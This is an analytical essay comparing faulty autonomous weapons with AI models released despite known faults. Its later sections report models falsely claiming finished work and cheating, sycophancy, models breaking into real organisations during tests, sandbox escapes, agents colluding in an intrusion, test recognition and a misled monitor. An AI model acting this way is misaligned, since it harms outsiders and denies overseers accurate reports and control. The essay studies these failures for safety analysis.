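The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, and the Army came to rely less on automatic fire. But it kept Patriot in service. The system had destroyed at least eight of the nine missiles, nothing else could have replaced it quickly, and the Army could restrict automatic fire without giving up the rest of the system. Ukraine has used Patriot since 2023.

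Patriot crews also responded quickly, keeping launchers on standby within ten days of the first two deaths, although this did not prevent the third. By contrast, the Israeli army reportedly kept using Lavender after finding that about one name in ten was wrong. The two systems differ in many ways, but Patriot's errors killed the coalition's own airmen, whose colleagues and commanders had strong reason to demand a change.

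### American buying and testing

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and a senior review, which should catch unreliable weapons before soldiers receive them. But it exempts some defensive roles from the senior review, including some much like Patriot's. The Pentagon has also said little publicly about which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever stopped one for being unreliable.

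The rules are under pressure. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to Just Security, a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended in early September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December.

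A Senate committee wanted to write the existing review into law. Its draft defence bill would require ways for operators to intervene, records of how a system selects targets, and a central database of failures and near misses. But the committee also used the bill to urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The office that would check whether weapons work in realistic conditions faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

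That cut matters because the reliability forecast depends on someone finding the faults. A testing office with a third of its former budget will probably find fewer of them, so weapons will seem more reliable than they are. Commanders who sincerely refuse to use unreliable weapons could then unknowingly approve more of them.

Failures have slowed some American programmes. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, which was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had reportedly delivered hundreds. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to make. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control large numbers of drones from different manufacturers. It moved the work to a new group within Special Operations Command instead of ending it.

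In November 2025 the same newspaper reported several failed trials of Anduril's technology. During a Navy exercise off California that May, more than a dozen drone boats running the company's software rejected commands and stopped in the water. Sailors warned that such failures could kill people. A ground test damaged the engine of the company's Fury unmanned jet, and a test of a drone interceptor started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of developing weapons and that these didn't reveal fundamental flaws.

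This is a reasonable defence of a test programme, since a company that never fails in testing probably isn't testing hard enough. It is less persuasive for a weapon that soldiers are already using. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. This is the clearest of these cases in which users abandoned a weapon because it was unreliable. The SBU could do so fairly easily because Ukraine makes many drones of its own.

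The failures delayed particular products, but they don't seem to have reduced the Pentagon's wish for autonomous weapons, and it has kept expanding its plans. In July 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to senior leaders (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). At the end of September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

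### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over the terms for military use of its Claude models. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical for national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

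The company also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei mainly objected that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and this objection would apply even if the software worked perfectly. So only the refusal about weapons is strong evidence for the reliability forecast.

Pentagon officials argued that the decision was theirs, and mostly did not argue that Claude was reliable enough. In a post quoted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026), spokesman Sean Parnell called it "common-sense" that the military should be able to use the technology for all lawful purposes, and said that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions.

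The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or might use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

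Anthropic didn't accept. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced the designation and banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Within hours, its rival OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon.

OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Opinion inside the rival companies was more divided than Hegseth's remark suggests. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

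The Pentagon also had a reliability argument, but about the supplier. An army that builds its plans around a model needs to know that the model will follow orders during a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. On this view, a model that refuses an order is unreliable even if the refusal is wise.

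That is a legitimate concern in general, but the evidence for it in this case was weak. Anthropic couldn't alter, shut down or even observe Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Its ban on autonomous weapons was only a term in a contract, which it had no technical means of enforcing. The government eventually conceded to the district court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. A day after Hegseth formally made the designation, his negotiator told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

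Hegseth had made two designations under separate laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. On 27 August the district court in California ruled one of them unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude to prevent certain military uses. That ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider in October, and the case was still open in mid-November.

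At a May hearing in the Washington case, two judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, Anthropic, was enough to justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic had itself warned about this unpredictability, which all such models share.

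It is unclear whether the refusal prevented any weapon from being built. As of July, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, so the Pentagon may not have been about to use Claude in one. The refusal made the disagreement public. Several senators introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI in the following months, but it is hard to know how much the dispute contributed.

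A refusal by one company does little to prevent a dangerous use of AI if other companies will supply the model instead. Suppose the Pentagon has five possible suppliers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Real companies influence each other, so one refusal might encourage more, but Anthropic's experience could also discourage others from refusing. The company told the district court that if the measures against it returned, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by billions of dollars.

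### What the cases have in common

The table compares who would suffer from the errors, what else the user could do, and who had the power to say no.

| Case | Who the errors hurt | Alternative | Who could refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy in Ukraine | Own troops near the front; civilians elsewhere | Piloted and guided drones | Army and government | Delayed, but trials continue |
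| Patriot's automatic fire | Friendly aircrews | More control by operators | Commanders | Restricted, but still in service |
| Replicator | Mainly the buyer | Existing weapons | Pentagon | Fell short, then moved to a new group |
| Anduril's drone-boat software | Navy crews nearby | Crewed boats | Navy | Failed trial, but no end to the wider push |
| Altius in Ukraine | The unit using it | Other drones | SBU | Use stopped |
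| Claude in autonomous weapons | Soldiers and civilians | Other companies' models | Anthropic | Pentagon turned to other suppliers |

Whether an alternative is available seems to matter most, which fits the decision rule. The SBU could switch to other drones, and Patriot crews could take more control themselves. But the Pentagon's alternative to Claude was another company's model, which might have had the same weakness. Armies can more easily reject an unreliable system if they have another weapon to use, but being able to change suppliers also makes it easier for them to ignore a warning that a system is unreliable.

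Harm to the user's own side also matters, particularly for how quickly an army reacts. In most of these cases the weapon had harmed its own side or was likely to, and the people who could refuse it often commanded the people it endangered. Such harm isn't necessary for an army to restrict a weapon, as Ukraine's restrictions on long-range drones show.

A weapon's price explains less about whether poor reliability limits its use. A buyer may hesitate to order an expensive drone that crashes, but a system as expensive as Patriot is also hard to replace, so its owner is more likely to restrict it than scrap it. A low price makes failures in trials easier to accept, as with the Molniya drones that Russia launched at petrol stations.

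## AI models released with known faults, and how far the comparison with weapons holds

An AI company with a faulty model can release it, restrict it or wait, much as an army can with a faulty weapon. The companies' decisions are more direct evidence about the reliability forecast than anything from Ukraine or Gaza, because some of the models' faults are misalignment, not just error.

### Models that overstate their work

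In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two widely used Anthropic models, on long and difficult projects. The researcher reports that the models often stopped early but said they had finished, and tended to skip the parts most likely to go wrong. On very hard tasks they quite commonly cheated without making this clear in their reports. When the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often left out substantial parts without mentioning it. Yet when the researcher asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered immediately that it hadn't.

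Having a second copy of the model review the work helped only partly. The reviewer sometimes read the first copy's write-up and accepted unfinished work as complete, occasionally even when the researcher had told it to look for that kind of cheating. Runs that cheated got less done but looked better, so a user who kept the run with the best review might keep a dishonest one.

The researcher doesn't think these models have a hidden plan. A likelier cause is that developers train them partly on tasks whose results are hard to check, so the training rewards work that looks good. Targeting software could develop the same fault if it were trained with rewards based on officers' approval.

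Anthropic knew about at least a related problem. Its system cards, the testing reports it publishes with its models, had described "overeagerness", such as using credentials without permission or deleting files to get a task done. But the researcher found the models much more misaligned in use than the system cards suggested. The researcher attributes some of the gap to unusual tasks and to Anthropic's reliance on its own measurements. Commercial incentives to understate problems may also have contributed.

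These are the impressions of one researcher who uses the models heavily, often pushes them to their limits, and gives no counts. They are still evidence about deployment, because the researcher kept using the models and wrote the essay with more help from Opus 4.6 than usual. A model that overstates its work can save its user a lot of time, just as a drone that usually misses can be worth its price.

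### Models withdrawn or held back

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the new version.

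OpenAI did limit deployment because of the fault, but only after the public complained. It had set aside its testers' warning. A model that flattered people more subtly might have stayed in use, since the trial users liked even this one.

Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, notes that it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public altogether. It could find unknown flaws in essentially all software, including every major operating system and browser, and if it had been released, anyone with a credit card could have used it to attack that software. Anthropic gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws in their own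 software before similar models became widely available.

Anthropic showed real restraint in holding back Mythos Preview, but it did so because the model was good at hacking, not because it was unreliable. Anthropic called it its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin", as quoted in *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of the system card. The company would presumably have sold a model that was worse at hacking. The case therefore supports the idea that developers will hold back AI they consider dangerous, but it is almost no evidence that they will hold back AI because it fails.

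About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a similar model to the public, Claude Fable 5, which blocks attempts at hacking (Schenck, *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*, 2026). Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without some of these safeguards, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that it initially went only to selected partners.

### Intrusions during tests

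In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had also broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents. In each test, the testers asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. But a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations.

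The models went wrong in different ways. Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the situation. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task eight times.

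Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. The models were misaligned in a fairly mild sense, in that they pursued the goal they had been given but went well past the limits their developers intended.

Anthropic had not expected the incidents. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. After the incidents, it tested eight models in a simulated exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. It also gave them coding tasks that they couldn't complete without testing the limits of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach.

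| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions more than twice as often as Opus 4.8, although the June assessment had described the two as similar. That assessment may have been accurate for the situations it covered, but Anthropic had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. The rates in the table don't predict how often the models would act this way in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic is also unsure whether the exercise ranks the models correctly.

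As with Lavender's errors, how common the fault seems depends on the denominator. The four incidents comprised seven test runs, and Anthropic found no others of similar severity in a search of about 481 million transcripts, a rate of one run in 69 million. But in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute had deliberately switched on internet access and given the model a hacking task. Few of the 481 million transcripts can have combined those conditions, so the low rate mostly reflects a lack of opportunity.

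### What happened to later releases

Both companies kept releasing models. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", saying the incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" three weeks later. The company released Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November, and vetted organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

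Anthropic had widened access to Mythos 5's abilities in August, after disclosing the first incidents. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the new users would receive only specific outputs, such as a repair for a software flaw, and couldn't steer the model themselves. This makes misuse much harder, but it doesn't directly address the risk of the model going too far without anyone asking it to.

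The incidents did change how Anthropic tests its models. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that the company now runs before each release. It gives a model routine tasks in a sandbox with deliberate weaknesses and puts something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier ones. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox's rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses, made models reach outside up to 96 percent less often. A 96 percent reduction would take a model from one case in three to about one in 75.

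The most serious behaviour also became rarer. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it knew that the model still sometimes did this.

Under a strict version of the reliability forecast, the pause would have been longer. Its defenders could reply that nobody has shown these models to be dangerous in ordinary use, and that Anthropic's normal safeguards, which the testers had switched off, would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. That is a fair defence of these particular releases, but it also means that Anthropic accepted a known fault because it trusted other layers of protection. An army might justify faulty targeting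 software in the same way if an officer has to approve each target.

### Whether faults show before use

The crew of an FPV drone usually learns within minutes that the drone has crashed. But Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January 2026 intrusion by the early version of Opus 4.6, although the whole episode was in its records. The faults Redwood Research describes are also easiest to miss on tasks that users find hard to check.

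Ordinary military tests can also miss faults of this kind. Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable, repeatable ways, while AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. An AI system can pass a demonstration in realistic conditions and still fail when it encounters something unlike its training data.

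Browne and Bailey also report that decision-makers worry leaders won't adopt routinely unreliable AI. That may well be true, but leaders could still adopt a system whose failures are rare or hard to recognise. Hidden faults therefore make misaligned AI more likely to be deployed than faulty drones. Lavender is the closer military parallel, since a wrong name on a list could also pass unnoticed.

### Whether copies fail together

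If each of 10,000 drones independently has a 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong target, about 100 will do so, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose 10,000 copies of an AI model work well unless some event, such as a faulty update, makes them all fail, and that event has a 1 percent chance of happening. The average is still 100 failures, but there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 10,000.

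A buyer who judges by past performance would prefer the AI model, because its record will probably be perfect until it fails. Shared faults can therefore encourage deployment and make its worst outcome much worse.

Real drones can also fail together. Every copy of a guidance module may lose track of a lorry in the shade, and a new jammer can defeat every drone of one model. But AI agents can recruit one another, which drones don't do. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated and that about 700 joined the attack. Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single copy working alone, so agents don't always fail as a group.

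Shared faults also make AI models less effective at checking each other's work. If a model makes a serious mistake in 10 percent of tasks and an independent reviewer catches nine in ten of those mistakes, 1 percent of tasks end with an uncaught mistake. That rises to 7 percent if the reviewer is a copy with the same blind spots and catches only three in ten. Redwood Research saw reviewers accept misleading write-ups, and Anthropic found that one type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

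Because all copies share the same model, a developer can repair them with one update. This makes a known fault easier to fix, but it also gives the developer another reason to release first and repair later.

### How much damage is possible

A drone can do about as much damage as its warhead allows, but an AI agent has no comparable limit because the damage depends on what it can access and how capable it is. This is why Anthropic thought Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model at the time, probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one but does 100 times as much damage each time, the expected damage is ten times as high.

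Wider use has a similar effect. The rate fell from 39 percent in Mythos 5 to 3.1 percent in Mythos 5.2, so the newer model would produce the same number of incidents with about 13 times as many opportunities. The use of AI agents could plausibly grow that much.

The possibility of very large damage should make people more cautious about AI than about drones, and Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on this. That possibility probably makes deployment less likely when the danger is easy to demonstrate. For example, Anthropic could show that Mythos Preview found real flaws in real software, but nobody can show in the same way that a future model would take power from its developers. Caution about that danger therefore depends much more on whether people find the arguments convincing.

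### Who bears the damage

When Claude skips half a task and reports success, it mainly harms the customer who paid for the work. That customer can complain or switch to a competitor, so the developer has a strong commercial reason to fix the fault. An army that bombs the wrong house in enemy territory doesn't usually face this pressure from its victims. Misaligned AI with everyday faults is therefore less likely to stay in use than faulty drones are.

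The test intrusions harmed outsiders who had bought nothing from Anthropic. Anthropic also bore some of the burden, though not necessarily as much as its victims, because it had to investigate, notify the organisations concerned and explain itself publicly.

In a catastrophe, the gap between the company's losses and the world's could be enormous. Suppose a release brings a company 50 units of profit and carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that costs the world a million units, of which the company bears 1,000. The company's expected loss from the disaster is 10 units, so it expects to come out 40 ahead, while the world as a whole expects a net loss of about 9,950. The company's own staff would also suffer in the disaster, which makes them more careful than a drone crew firing at a distant town, but a selfish company could still gain by going ahead with the release.

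### Whether anyone can recall the system

An army cannot recall a guided drone once jamming has cut its link, but it can stop launching that type of drone the next day. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can switch off every copy. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within three days of its release. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended three days after their release, following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. That suspension was unrelated to unreliability, and access later resumed, but it shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model.

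The ability to withdraw a model makes releasing it more attractive. Suppose a release earns the developer 10 units a month if the model is sound and costs it 30 a month if the model is faulty, with a 40 percent chance of a fault. If the model has to stay in use for a year, the expected result is

0.6 × 120 − 0.4 × 360 = −72,

so the developer should wait. If it can withdraw a faulty model after one month, the expected result is

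0.6 × 120 − 0.4 × 30 = 60,

so it should go ahead. But this works only if the fault appears within the month. If the fault stays hidden all year, the true expected result is still −72, although the developer released the model expecting to gain 60.

Some models can't be recalled because their developers let anyone download them. Even a hosted model can become hard to withdraw once customers depend on it, and governments at war, which Kempkey and colleagues worry about, might find it hardest. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as putting a flaw into a program that thousands of companies have installed. The option of recall probably makes misaligned AI more likely to be released and its ordinary faults less harmful.

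### Whether a system behaves well only during tests

An AI model might be able to recognize when it is being tested and behave better to get approved. A drone's software can't do this on a test range, so the comparison with weapons gives almost no guidance about this problem.

Suppose 5 percent of the models that a developer considers releasing are seriously misaligned, and sound models always pass the tests. If the tests catch 90 percent of the misaligned models, only about 0.5 percent of the models that pass are misaligned. If misaligned models usually recognise the tests and the tests catch only 10 percent of them, about 4.5 percent of the models that pass are misaligned, which is barely below the original 5 percent.

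Current models recognise many tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they were treating a situation as a test. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 35 percent of those for Mythos 5.1, these signs seemed connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the audits made the model look better or worse than it is.

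In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, models took severely harmful actions only when they had described something about the situation as fake in their written reasoning. The exercise may overstate the danger if the models behaved worse because they correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt. But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation. And when Anthropic asked it about possible harm, it was more willing to admit some if told that no outside observer would see the answer.

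Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, but lists as a limitation of its analysis that a model might recognize a test without anyone detecting it. There is no good evidence that any released model has behaved well in tests as part of a plan to gain influence later. If one did, its unreliability wouldn't prevent its deployment, because it would appear reliable to the developer. Misaligned AI is therefore more likely to be deployed than a faulty drone, though nobody can currently estimate how much more likely.

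### Early failures as warnings

One counterargument is that AI will fail in small ways before it fails in large ones, and that developers will use the warnings to fix it. Several cases fit this pattern. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update. Anthropic added the situations from its incidents to its standard tests, built monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox, and set stricter requirements for outside partners. The US Army likewise restricted Patriot's automatic fire after fatal accidents.

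The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 looks like the best evidence for this reply, but the timing complicates it. Anthropic disclosed its first incidents on 30 July and released Mythos 5.1 about a month later, so some of the relevant training had probably happened before anyone knew about the incidents. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally been declining across its models for some time, and suspects that better training environments were responsible. If so, ordinary development had already reduced the fault before the warning, which is good news about alignment but makes the improvement weaker evidence that warnings work.

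The newest models also showed the least biased reasoning on an evaluation that Anthropic had kept out of training, so the decline doesn't seem to come only from training models to pass one test. But the company never found a single root cause, so it can't be sure that it has removed the problem.

A researcher at Redwood Research gives about a 70 percent chance that the cheating and overselling will be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45 percent that they will be virtually gone, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as today's tasks are for current models. But the researcher thinks similar faults will very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what counts as good work. Much AI safety research is of that kind, so the faults could last longest in the work where developers most need to trust the answers.

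### Getting used to failure

The opposite reply is that people grow used to failures and carry on. Drone crews treat a lost drone as routine, and Israeli officers reportedly accepted a known error rate in Lavender. Anthropic's risk rating rose a step after its models broke into real organisations, and the company released new models within weeks.

That sequence doesn't prove that anyone became complacent, because a developer that correctly judges a risk to be small will also carry on, and the two can look the same from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was still low in November. He thinks most of the company's decisions have been good, but complains that it gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a model has crossed a threshold. Without a threshold set in advance, a developer can raise its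 risk estimate from "very low" to "low", and perhaps later to "moderate", without reaching a point where it had promised to stop.

Commercial pressure can also push developers to relax safeguards that annoy customers. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are just as strong. If so, it has only stopped blocking harmless requests. These safeguards are against misuse rather than misalignment, but they are an example of errors that customers notice unevenly, since a customer sees every wrongly blocked request and may never see one that the model should have refused.

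The two replies conflict less than they seem to, because people can repair the faults they measure and get used to the rest. If developers repair faults by repeatedly choosing the training methods whose models look best in use, they will usually get better models, but Redwood Research points out that the same selection also favours schemers, AIs that behave well for now in order to gain power later. Unreliability gives some protection against schemers, since a model that loses track during a week's work probably can't carry out a long plan against its developers either. Developers remove that protection as they make models more dependable.
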